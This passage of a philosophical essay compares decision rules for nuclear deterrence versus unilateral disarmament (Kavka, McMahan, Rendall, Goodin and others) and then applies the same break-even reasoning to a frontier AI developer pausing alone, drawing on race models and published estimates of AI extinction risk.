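Caplan thinks this could matter a great deal. In his Econlib post, he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died, so a totalitarian regime can last only if it finds successors who still believe in it. A regime with freer rivals must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind, but a totalitarian world government would have no rivals and so would not face that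 choice.

Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. That figure covers every way such a government might arise, so it is not an estimate of how long Soviet domination would have lasted. The chance that Soviet domination would become permanent once it had begun could be higher than 5 per cent, because the hardest step would already have happened. It could also be much lower, because an American government that merely deferred to Moscow would be far from a totalitarian world state.

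There were also good reasons to expect Soviet control to fail. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. The Soviet Union would have had to do this while facing a hostile American population and a hostile China.

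Even so, if the calculation includes a small chance of extinction, it should also include a small chance of permanent domination. Suppose that disarming cuts the chance of war by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 8. If one war in 100 would cause extinction and one case of domination in 100 would become permanent, disarming lowers the chance of extinction by 0.04 points and raises the chance of permanent domination by 0.08. Considering only these two disasters, disarming is better only if extinction is more than twice as bad as permanent domination. If only one case of domination in 1,000 would become permanent, disarming is better even if the two are equally bad.

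Extinction would be worse than permanent domination if life under domination were like life in Poland in the 1980s, since billions of people would still have lives worth living. Extinction might not be worse if the regime were permanently like Stalin's. McMahan's premise is therefore fairly safe for the milder kinds of domination, which also seem the most likely, but he does not give the argument it needs for the worst kinds.

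Caplan also warns that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to accept a world government that then becomes totalitarian. But he says nuclear war is the only threat in the book he was discussing that gives him pause.

### Deterrence at the expense of later generations

Rendall accepts the main claim of deterrence's defenders, that nuclear weapons make war between great powers less likely, but argues that deterrence is still unjust. Unless international politics changes fundamentally, a small yearly risk will eventually produce a catastrophic war. Deterrence benefits the generations before that war, while the generations after it suffer most of the harm.

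Rendall would find the bargain easier to defend if only one unlucky generation suffered. Each generation would then take the same gamble, and the benefits to the winners might outweigh the harm to the one that lost. But a large nuclear war would also harm every later generation. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Rendall (2021) therefore calls future generations the largest group of victims.

He tests deterrence against three theories of justice. People who did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would not agree to it, since they might well live after the war. Deterrence also denies later generations a planet as good as the one their ancestors inherited. On a utilitarian view, centuries of suffering would outweigh the earlier benefits.

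Parfit's point about identity is a bigger problem for Rendall than for McMahan. Exploitation seems to require victims, but most people born long after a nuclear war would not have existed without the policies that led to it. Rendall replies in a footnote that this reasoning has unacceptable implications, since it would also mean that squandering resources harms nobody in the distant future. He adds that people whose lives were wretched could still complain. McMahan's impersonal approach seems safer because it allows a ruined future to count as bad without being worse for anyone in particular.

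Joseph Nye objects that future generations would want liberty as well as life. Rendall answers that the damage from a nuclear war might last much longer than political ideals do. He asks whether the Crusaders would have been entitled to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) makes the same point about the Cold War, arguing that communist rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, but the effects of a nuclear war could have been permanent. This reply is strong where a war would do lasting damage to the whole world, but weaker where the risk is of a limited war.

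In The Strategist, Nye says we owe future generations roughly equal chances of survival, which does not require removing all risk. But if the yearly risk of war stays at 1 per cent, people born a century from now have only a 37 per cent chance of inheriting a world that has avoided nuclear war, and those who do will face the same yearly risk as people today. Equal chances would require the risk to fall over time. Nye hopes it will, while Rendall sees little reason to expect a steady decline.

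Rendall thinks that states without nuclear weapons should not build them, even if this makes conquest or blackmail more likely. But he does not conclude that the United States should have disarmed alone, because a state that already has nuclear weapons cannot reliably commit itself not to rearm in a crisis, and a race to rearm could make a catastrophic war more likely. He therefore recommends that Russia and the United States each cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads, and suggests that Britain and France, which face less danger, consider giving theirs up.

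He would accept this minimum deterrence even if it made war somewhat more likely, because a war with so few warheads would do much less lasting damage. Suppose that large arsenals carry a 4 per cent chance of war and that one such war in 100 would cause extinction, making the extinction risk 0.04 per cent. If small arsenals raised the chance of war to 6 per cent, but only one of those wars in 2,000 would cause extinction, the risk would fall to 0.003 per cent. Unilateral disarmament would be better for future generations only if it reduced the risk even further, and it might not if it failed and ended in a new arms race.

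## Choosing without reliable probabilities

The calculations so far have needed figures that nobody had, such as the yearly risk of nuclear war or how much worse extinction would be than Soviet domination. In a 1980 essay, Kavka accepted that a government could not reliably measure the probabilities or how bad the outcomes would be, but thought it could still rank them. War would be worse than domination, but war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarming. On this view, the United States had to choose between risking war and accepting a larger risk of domination, the lesser disaster.

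Kavka called this situation "two-dimensional uncertainty". In the definition McMahan quotes, the chooser has no reliable numbers for probabilities or utilities (how good or bad the outcomes are), but is confident about how they rank. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* suggests that the rational response to a possible catastrophe depends partly on whether we have numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood, or neither. Kavka's government has only comparisons, so it needs a rule that works without numbers but still takes account of which disaster is more likely.

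### Maximin, dominance and expected value

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The worst outcome of deterrence is a two-sided nuclear war. If the worst outcome of disarming is Soviet domination, or a one-sided attack followed by domination, maximin recommends disarming.

Kavka thought maximin was not a plausible rule for this kind of choice. It would favour disarming even if war under deterrence had one chance in a billion and domination after disarming were certain. It also favours disarming only if a disarmed United States would not rearm in a crisis and then fight. If that might happen, two-sided war is the worst outcome of both policies, and maximin favours neither, even if disarming makes that war far less likely.

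One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. The simplest dominance argument for disarming looks like this:

| | Soviet Union attacks | Soviet Union does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Two-sided war | Peace, but with the cost of the weapons |
| Disarming | One-sided attack | Peace, without that cost |

Disarming is better in both columns, but the argument works only if the choice of policy has no effect on whether the Soviet Union attacks, and the purpose of deterrence is to make an attack less likely. With the earlier death tolls of 150 million for a two-sided war and 10 million for a one-sided attack, a 1 per cent chance of attack under deterrence gives 1.5 million expected deaths, while a 40 per cent chance after disarming gives 4 million. The table also leaves out blackmail. Deterrence would probably do better in a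 column for attempted blackmail, so disarming would no longer dominate.

Expected value takes account of both likelihood and severity. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, explains that an option that will probably turn out best can therefore still be the wrong choice if it creates a small chance of a great disaster. To know whether that chance should decide the matter, we have to judge how bad the disaster would be. Kavka rejected expected value here because he thought nobody could judge this, or estimate the probabilities, reliably enough to multiply the two.

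Lackey used the same rules two years later and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Knowt's study notes, *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*, he considered maximin (which he called minimax), dominance, disaster avoidance and expected value, and found that all four counted against nuclear arsenals. The expected-value result depends on his factor of fifteen, and the maximin result depends on the one-sided attack being the smaller disaster.

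Lackey could even turn disaster avoidance, Kavka's own rule, against deterrence. The two men seem to have had different disasters in mind. Knowt describes Lackey's aim as reducing the odds of global nuclear conflict, while Kavka also counted Soviet domination as a disaster. Kavka agreed that deterrence carried the greater chance of nuclear war. If nuclear war were the only disaster that counted, his rule would favour disarming.

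### The Disaster Avoidance Principle

Kavka's rule applies to a choice between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty. As quoted by McMahan, it says that "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Applying it means adding up the chances of all the disasters each option might bring, without weighting them by severity, and choosing the option with the smaller total. Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

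The rule applies only when the chooser lacks reliable numbers for the relevant probabilities but can still rank them, and when the worse disaster is not too likely. Someone who had reliable numbers could calculate expected values instead. Kavka conceded that if nuclear war under deterrence were highly probable, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster as small as possible would matter more.

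For example, suppose deterrence carried a 60 per cent chance of war and a 1 per cent chance of domination, and disarming a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of domination. Deterrence has the lower total chance of disaster, 61 per cent against 65. But disaster is more likely than not under either policy, and disarming makes it much more likely that the disaster will be domination, the lesser of the two. Kavka's exception allows a government to disarm in this case.

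McMahan thinks the exception may cover the actual Cold War, because he considers the risk of war under deterrence significant. That seems to stretch the exception, since even a risk of 1 per cent a year, which is higher than several of the published estimates, would leave a substantial chance (74 per cent) of avoiding war for thirty years.

The main argument for Kavka's rule is that avoiding both disasters is far better than suffering either. A government that cannot say how much worse war is than domination can still try to avoid both. Similarly, many patients would choose an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death over one with a 20 per cent risk of permanent paralysis, even if they thought death was worse, because the first gives them a better chance of coming through unharmed. But expected value also supports that choice, as long as death is less than ten times as bad as paralysis.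 A better test is a case where the worse disaster is so much worse that the two rules disagree, and there the patient's choice is less obvious.

The Disaster Avoidance Principle could also fill a gap in Kavka's moral argument. In the opening essay of his 1987 book, he assumes that utilitarian considerations override other moral ones when a great deal is at stake, subject to some restrictions. One is that the most useful act must carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He says a great deal can be at stake even when nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities, as long as some possible outcomes differ enormously in value. But then something other than expected utility has to determine which act is best on utilitarian grounds, and the principle could do this. If it is a bad rule, his defence of forming an intention to retaliate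 loses some of its support, at least where reliable expected utilities are unavailable.

### Where the principle and expected value disagree

The following figures are invented. The last column multiplies the badness of each outcome (1 for domination, 5 for war) by its percentage chance.

| | Chance of war | Chance of domination | Total chance of disaster | Expected badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
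| Deterrence | 5% | 1% | 6% | 26 |
| Disarming | 2% | 10% | 12% | 20 |

The Disaster Avoidance Principle favours deterrence, because disaster is half as likely under deterrence as under disarmament. Expected value favours disarming, because lowering the chance of war by 3 percentage points outweighs raising the chance of domination by 9. This holds only if war is more than three times as bad as domination. If war is less bad than that, both rules favour deterrence.

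Kavka could reply that the conflict appears only because the example supplies numbers. Someone who had those numbers would not need his principle, and without them no one could know that following it leads to the worse option. This is a fair reply to the example as it stands, but people often know more than a ranking even when they can't give exact values. Someone might be sure that war is more than three times as bad as domination without knowing whether it is ten or a thousand times as bad. Given the probabilities in the table, that is enough to favour disarming, but Kavka's principle does not take it into account.

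The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. Suppose that, under both policies, four fifths of the risk of domination in the table is of a milder kind that would leave Americans running their own affairs. If we don't count this milder kind as a disaster, the total risk of disaster falls to 5.2 per cent for deterrence and 4 per cent for disarming, so the principle now favours disarming.

Stewart (2024) remarks in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that drawing such a line in a substantive way already assumes a good deal about how far we can measure value. This is awkward for Kavka, whose principle is supposed to need only a ranking. A ranking places domination below the status quo and above war, but it doesn't determine whether domination belongs with war on the bad side of the line.

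Stewart also proves two general results about rules that resemble Kavka's, building on earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. The first concerns a rule that rejects whichever option is more likely to bring catastrophe, and allows either when catastrophe is equally likely. This rule conflicts with the modest requirement that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. Suppose one policy has an 8 per cent chance of war and a 2 per cent chance of domination, and another has a 2 per cent chance of war and an 8 per cent chance of domination. Both have a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so the rule allows either, but the second is clearly better because war is the worse disaster. Kavka could fix this by using severity to break ties.

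The second result, which is harder to avoid, concerns a weaker rule that rejects an option only when catastrophe is substantially more likely under it. Even this rule is inconsistent with accepting a substantially higher chance of catastrophe in a single case for the sake of better chances elsewhere. The two statements nearly contradict each other, so the proof is not surprising, but the result matters because it holds even if we cannot compare the likelihood of many events or the value of many outcomes. A defender of such a rule therefore can't avoid the problem by appealing to deep uncertainty. Kavka's rule is narrower because it covers only choices between disasters, and by making an exception for a likely war, he already admits that severity must sometimes outweigh a lower total risk. He therefore needs to explain why it never does so when war is less likely.

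### McMahan's objection to the ranking

McMahan makes a different objection, which applies even if the principle is sound. The principle compares the total probability of war and domination under deterrence with their total probability after disarming. Kavka's case rests on the assumption that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarming. That ranks only two of the four probabilities, which is not enough to determine which total is smaller.

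Suppose that deterrence carries a 5 per cent chance of war and a 4 per cent chance of domination, while disarming carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 7 per cent chance of domination. Kavka's assumption holds, since 5 is less than 7. But the total is 9 per cent for deterrence and 8 per cent for disarming, so his principle favours disarming.

To be sure of his conclusion from rankings alone, Kavka must also assume that war after disarming is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. The earlier example meets this condition, with a 2 per cent chance of war after disarming and a 1 per cent chance of domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts that the assumption was true in reality. He expects war after disarming to be very unlikely, while Nitze and others warned that even an armed America could be coerced. Taking those warnings more seriously makes domination under deterrence seem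 more likely, which weakens Kavka's argument.

Kavka could repair the argument by comparing how much disarming would change each risk. Deterrence has the smaller total chance of disaster if disarming would raise the chance of domination by more than it would lower the chance of war. Someone might be confident of that without figures, but it is a more demanding judgement than the one Kavka began with because it compares the sizes of the two changes.

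Stated this way, Kavka's principle is much closer to McMahan's than their conclusions suggest. Both compare the rise in the chance of domination with the fall in the chance of war, but McMahan's rule allows disarming as long as the rise is not significantly greater than the fall. The two rules therefore conflict only when the rise is slightly greater. If disarming lowered the chance of war from 5 to 1 per cent and raised the chance of domination from 1 to 6 per cent, Kavka's principle would favour deterrence and McMahan's would favour disarming. In the earlier example the rise is three times the fall, so McMahan's rule would not support disarming either, although expected value would if war were five times as bad as domination. Kavka and McMahan thus disagree mostly about how Soviet leaders would behave and how dangerous deterrence was, and little about how to choose under uncertainty.

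### Goodin's doubt about probabilities

In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that nobody can have reliable probabilities for nuclear war, so a government should try to make the disaster impossible and not merely unlikely. He is replying to the conventional wisdom among American strategists. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had mocked the wish, after Pearl Harbor, to make the country "war-proof", and warned against getting carried away by a search for certainty where none was available. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group likewise advised Americans to keep reducing the likelihood of war while accepting that they could not remove the possibility. Goodin responds that we should not give up certainty too readily either, in cases where we can reasonably hope to have it.

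Much supports his doubt about the numbers. Rendall says we have no way to tell whether the risk of nuclear war over the previous half century was 40 per cent or only 15. Hellman, who wants to apply engineering risk analysis to deterrence, admits that deterrence differs from engineered systems. A cooling pump in a nuclear power station is usually either working or broken, whereas crises vary by degree, it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous, and much depends on how people behave.

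But a very rough estimate is sometimes enough. Both of Rendall's figures are above one in fifteen, so with Lackey's ratio of deaths, either figure would favour disarming over that period, however likely an attack is. The uncertainty matters when the plausible figures fall on both sides of a break-even point, which depends on the other inputs and so has to be calculated.

Goodin's preference for making war impossible rather than improbable is more persuasive over long periods. As Rendall argues, even a small yearly risk of war will almost certainly lead to one eventually unless the risk keeps falling. So for someone who cares about the next thousand years, a policy that makes war unlikely each year is very different from one that rules it out.

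Disarming alone rules out very little. It makes a two-sided nuclear war impossible only while the United States stays disarmed. A Soviet attack, Soviet domination, a nuclear war between other countries and American rearmament would all remain possible. If every available policy leaves some disaster possible, we cannot use a rule of making disaster impossible to choose between them. Goodin might say that we should at least rule out the worst disaster. But that rule is close to maximin and shares its fault of accepting any increase, however large, in the chance of a lesser disaster.

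His doubt also creates a problem for Kavka, who needs to rank probabilities without reliable estimates of them. Some rankings are possible without figures, such as that a two-sided war is less likely when one side has no nuclear weapons. But Kavka's main comparison is between war under deterrence and domination after disarming. Neither has ever happened, and they would occur under different policies and for different reasons. Anyone who thinks it hopeless to estimate either probability should not be very confident about which is larger.

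### Outcomes without a common scale

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argue that outcomes like these are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures them all. Lives, freedom and justice are different kinds of good, so there is no total amount of harm for a policy to minimise. If they are right, the utilitarian cases for disarmament and deterrence both fail.

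They still think the West should give up its nuclear weapons, but their reason, which is close to Kenny's, is that intending to kill innocent people is always wrong. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, they also reject keeping the weapons as a bluff, because even if a president were bluffing, the submarine crews could not be.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez consider the consequences of disarming irrelevant to their argument, and they do not claim that those consequences would be better. They expect the Soviet Union to use its nuclear monopoly to extract economic and political concessions. At best, they think, Western countries would resemble Finland, which governed itself but took care not to offend Moscow, and at worst they would share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books finds this too gloomy, because the Soviet Union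 could hardly cope with Poland and would not want to govern the richer societies of the West. He also warns that extremist leaders might come to power in a disarmed West and rebuild the arsenal.

Some outcomes can be compared without a common scale. In their own prediction, they treat Finland's fate as better than Poland's, and they need no scale to do so, because Poland was worse off in freedom and no better off in other ways that matter here. The same may be true of war and domination. If McMahan is right that the survivors of a nuclear war would live under authoritarian rule anyway, war would kill more people than domination and leave the survivors no freer, so we can rank war as worse without deciding how many lives freedom is worth.

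The objection has more force against expected value, which depends on how much worse war would be than domination. In the table comparing Kavka's principle with expected value, the answer depended on whether war was more than three times as bad as domination. If there is no fact about that, expected value gives no answer.

One response is to work with a range of probabilities and values. Stewart describes a rule, developed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, that considers all those a reasonable person could hold. It keeps any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one combination of them. A second, more cautious rule can then choose among the remaining options.

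Suppose that, with the probabilities in that table, it is reasonable to think war anywhere from two to five times as bad as domination. If war is twice as bad, the expected badness is 11 for deterrence and 14 for disarming. If it is five times as bad, the figures are 26 and 20. Each policy is therefore better on some reasonable view, and the choice between them depends on the cautious rule. If that rule is Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, the choice is deterrence. But if every reasonable view makes war more than three times as bad, disarming is better on all of them and the cautious rule is not needed. Using the Disaster Avoidance Principle in this way, to settle cases that the weighing leaves open but not to overrule a clear result, seems better than the use Kavka gave it.

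Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would not accept this, because they think no set of weights is reasonable. That makes their objection consistent, but anyone who accepts it cannot argue from consequences that saving millions of lives would justify a tiny loss of freedom.

### Choosing the policy that can withstand the most error

A more recent method uses no probabilities. Ben-Haim's *Uncertainty and Deterrence* argues that when our knowledge is very poor, it makes little sense to look for the option with the best outcome, because we do not know which one that is. It recommends deciding what the worst tolerable outcome would be, then choosing the option that keeps us within that limit even if our expectations turn out to be badly wrong. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing, where to satisfice means to meet an essential requirement without seeking the best possible result.

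The method matters most when one option looks better but is also much more uncertain. Ben-Haim's example is Israel's decision to attack its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. On his reading, Israel could expect less destruction if it did not start a war, given the information available. But that expectation was very uncertain, since the other side might have struck first and done far more damage. Attacking was therefore the more robust choice if Israel could tolerate the losses of a war it had started, while waiting was more robust if it could tolerate only very small losses. Ben-Haim does not claim that Israeli leaders reasoned this way.

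The choice between deterring and disarming is similar. Deterrence looks better if everything goes as expected, but its worst outcome is much worse. The table is a simplified illustration.

| How wrong expectations prove | Worst outcome under deterrence | Worst outcome after disarming |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Peace and full independence | Peace, with some loss of influence |
| Moderately | A serious crisis that ends without nuclear war | Soviet domination |
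| Badly | Two-sided nuclear war | One-sided attack followed by domination |

Deterrence is the more robust policy for someone who could not tolerate losing independence, because it preserves independence even if expectations prove moderately wrong, whereas disarming does so only if they prove right. Disarming is more robust for someone who could tolerate domination, or even a limited attack, but not a war that destroyed both societies, because the outcome stays within that limit in all three rows. Maximin favors disarming in both cases, since it uses only the last row. Ben-Haim likewise notes that his own method can differ from a worst-case rule when the decision-maker needs a result better than the worst case allows.

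This describes the political disagreement of the 1980s rather well, because supporters and opponents of deterrence often differed less about what might happen than about which outcome they could not accept. It also avoids Kavka's practice of adding together the chances of war and domination as if they were equally bad.

The method still depends on judgements about likelihood, because it is hard to decide which surprises belong in which row without some idea of how easily each could happen. The table treats nuclear war under deterrence as the result of a very large error, but McMahan, who worried about false alarms, might have put it in the middle row. A moderate error would then be enough to make either policy fail the person who puts independence first, and deterrence would no longer be the more robust choice even for them.

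## The same calculation for an AI developer that pauses alone

A company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, can face a choice much like the one between nuclear deterrence and disarmament. It may believe the industry is building something that could cause a catastrophe, but also fear what would happen if it stopped and its rivals did not. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or delays frontier training or release while its rivals remain free to continue. The terms of the nuclear argument carry over roughly as follows.

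| Nuclear case | AI case |
|---|---|
| Keeping the deterrent | Continuing development |
| Disarming alone | Pausing alone |
| Two-sided nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
| Soviet domination | A less careful or authoritarian rival in the lead |
| Soviet cuts in response | Rivals pause too |
| American rearmament | The company resumes training |

An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.

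The main difference is that a developer can't rule out an AI catastrophe by pausing alone. A country that disarms rules out a two-sided nuclear war with its rival, because such a war requires two nuclear powers, but an AI catastrophe requires only one developer. If a rival loses control of its system, the company that paused suffers along with everyone else, so the value of its pause depends largely on whether rivals follow.

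A pause also gives up less than disarmament does. The company keeps the models it has and can start training again, so a pause is closer to a unilateral freeze on new weapons. But AI is advancing so quickly that a company that paused for a few years might end up about as far behind as if it had given up its models.

### The break-even chance that rivals follow

Let c be the risk of catastrophe if nobody pauses, a the risk if one company pauses and the others follow, and b the risk if it pauses and they do not. Let f be the chance that they follow. Then:

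risk after pausing = f × a + (1 − f) × b

If a is lower than b, pausing reduces the risk when:

f > (b − c) / (b − a)

The top of the fraction is how much pausing raises the risk if rivals don't follow, and the bottom is how much lower the risk is if they follow than if they don't. Suppose that c is 10 per cent, a is 6 per cent and b is 11 per cent. Here b is higher than c because the company that paused was more careful than the ones that overtook it. Pausing then lowers the risk if the chance that rivals follow is above 20 per cent. If delay does as much harm as one extra percentage point of risk, the chance must be above 40 per cent.

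These figures and those in the next table are only illustrations. The next table keeps c at 10 per cent and a at 6 per cent.

| Risk if nobody follows (b) | Break-even f, no other cost | Break-even f, cost equal to one point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | None: pausing helps anyway | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 11% | 20% | 40% |
| 12% | 33% | 50% |
| 14% | 50% | 63% |

In the first row, a unilateral pause lowers the risk even if nobody follows. This could happen if the pause made rivals feel less pressure to hurry, so they took more care. In the second row, the pause makes no difference by itself, so any chance that others follow makes it a net benefit, before counting other drawbacks.

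So far the formula includes only the risk of catastrophe. Someone who also fears an authoritarian rival has to add that danger, as McMahan did with Soviet domination. Suppose that pausing without followers raises the chance of such a rival taking the lead by 20 percentage points, and that this outcome is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. This adds the equivalent of two percentage points of catastrophic risk, so b becomes 13 per cent and the break-even chance rises from 20 to 43 per cent. The break-even chance would be higher for someone who thought the rival's rule might be permanent.

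"Others follow" is also a simplification. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) in 37 countries. Several belonged to groups that dismissed safety concerns. Few of the programmes could have kept up with the leading companies, but if only two or three rivals joined a pause, the risk would be between a and b.

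### Models of races and pauses

Much of the formal work on the subject goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the earlier paper's model as a race in which each firm has a certain capability and chooses how safe to be. Precautions slow a firm down, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut safety to get ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

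The model also includes a number, e, for how much a firm minds losing to a rival. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here e corresponds to the badness of Soviet domination in McMahan's argument. Suppose that a company could either win the race or stand aside for a rival whose system is 90 per cent likely to be safe. If e is zero, the company should stand aside unless its own system would be safer. If e is 0.5, standing aside is worth 0.45, so the company does better to race even with a system that is 46 per cent likely to be safe. If a firm minds losing enough, it can therefore seem reasonable to build a system far more dangerous than the rival's.

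*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives a reason to worry less about a rival becoming dominant. Nobody can use AI to dominate everyone else without staying in control of the most powerful systems. If a race makes loss of control more likely, it also makes the winner, friendly or hostile, less likely to dominate. This seems right, but it doesn't help much if the rival is the one developer that keeps control.

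*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, using illustrative numbers. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that goes faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also increases a danger to all three. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

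With no common rule, the labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer it as an estimate. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, capability research almost stops, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. If a single lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

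In the notation above, c is 75, b is 57 and a is 6. Because b is lower than c, the pause helps even if the rivals never adopt the same pace. It achieves just over a quarter of what the common rule would.

Most of that benefit comes from assuming that each lab accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so that one lab's near-stop removes almost a third of it whatever the others do. If the two rivals carried on at 50 per cent, the risk would still fall to about 61 per cent, so their slowing down accounts for only about four of the 18 points. The assumption fits a danger that each project adds separately, such as an accident during its own training runs. It fits less well if the danger comes from whichever lab first builds a system nobody can control, since the remaining labs would build one anyway.

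All three labs in the model also spend the same share of their computing power on safety, so the model can't represent the usual argument against pausing alone, which is that a careless company would take the careful one's place.

In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without winning it, and by speeding up if it is worth less than that. A voluntary promise by all three to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as the industry would require if it acted jointly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever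 the others do. In the formula, f therefore has to be the chance that rivals follow and then keep their word.

The length of the pause matters as much as who joins it. If Gan's common rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47 per cent. A three-month pause that everyone joined would presumably leave *a* much closer to *c*, unless the labs used the time to arrange a longer one.

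Other models suggest that f depends on how dangerous rivals think the race is and on who pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, as Gan reports it, two firms share a risk of disaster and race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing one is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

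Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This gives some hope that rivals would respond to restraint by showing restraint themselves. But a leader that pauses for too long falls behind, and may then cut corners when it resumes. Players in a simplified game also have much less at stake than companies with investors and large contracts for computing power.

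### The cost of delay

A pause would postpone benefits that had no real counterpart in the nuclear debate. Nuclear weapons were worth keeping, if at all, for what they prevented, whereas advanced AI might cure diseases and extend lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth accepting for those benefits, counting only people already alive.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well and cures ageing, they might have 1,400. A launch that carries a risk x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if:

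(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Readers have objected that the same calculation would justify killing 97 per cent of people with certainty so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The lotteries of Lackey's dictator raised a similar problem.

A pause only postpones the launch, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant here. In these models, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. Otherwise, the best wait is mostly less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research advances very fast, and would reduce the risk very little if it advances very slowly. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best policy is then often to pause for some months or a few years after reaching AGI and before deploying it widely.

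These results concern timing for the world as a whole, not for a single company. Bostrom warns that a pause might just move the work to less scrupulous developers, in which case b is higher than c.

Bostrom says that about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, delaying it by 15 or 16 months would lead to about as many deaths as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. His timing models give a higher death toll from waiting because they use a constant yearly death rate of one in 40, about three times the present rate.

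The world suffers this loss only if the benefits arrive later. If nobody follows the company that pauses, its rivals will deliver them at about the same time. In the first illustration, subtracting one point for delay only when rivals follow lowers the break-even chance from 40 per cent to 25. The company's own losses, by contrast, are largest when its rivals carry on. If the one point stands for those losses alone, and is subtracted only when rivals carry on, the break-even chance is 33 per cent. A critic who counts both the world's delay and the company's ruin in every case is overcounting.

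Delay also looks much less harmful to anyone who accepts McMahan's view of future generations. Extinction would eliminate a future that might last millions of years, while a year's delay would take almost nothing from it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself said in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people.

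### Estimates of the risk

If pausing has no other disadvantages, the overall level of risk doesn't affect the break-even point, because doubling a, b and c leaves the ratio unchanged. With a fixed disadvantage, the level matters a good deal. The next table keeps the proportions of the first illustration, with a at 60% of c and b 10% higher than c, and adds a fixed disadvantage equal to one point of risk.

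| Risk if nobody pauses (c) | Break-even chance that rivals follow |
|---|---|
| 2% | Pausing is never worth it |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 16% | 33% |
| 50% | 24% |

Published estimates cover this whole range. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5 per cent and the other had a median of 10 per cent.

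Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives 46 per cent, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more than 95 per cent.

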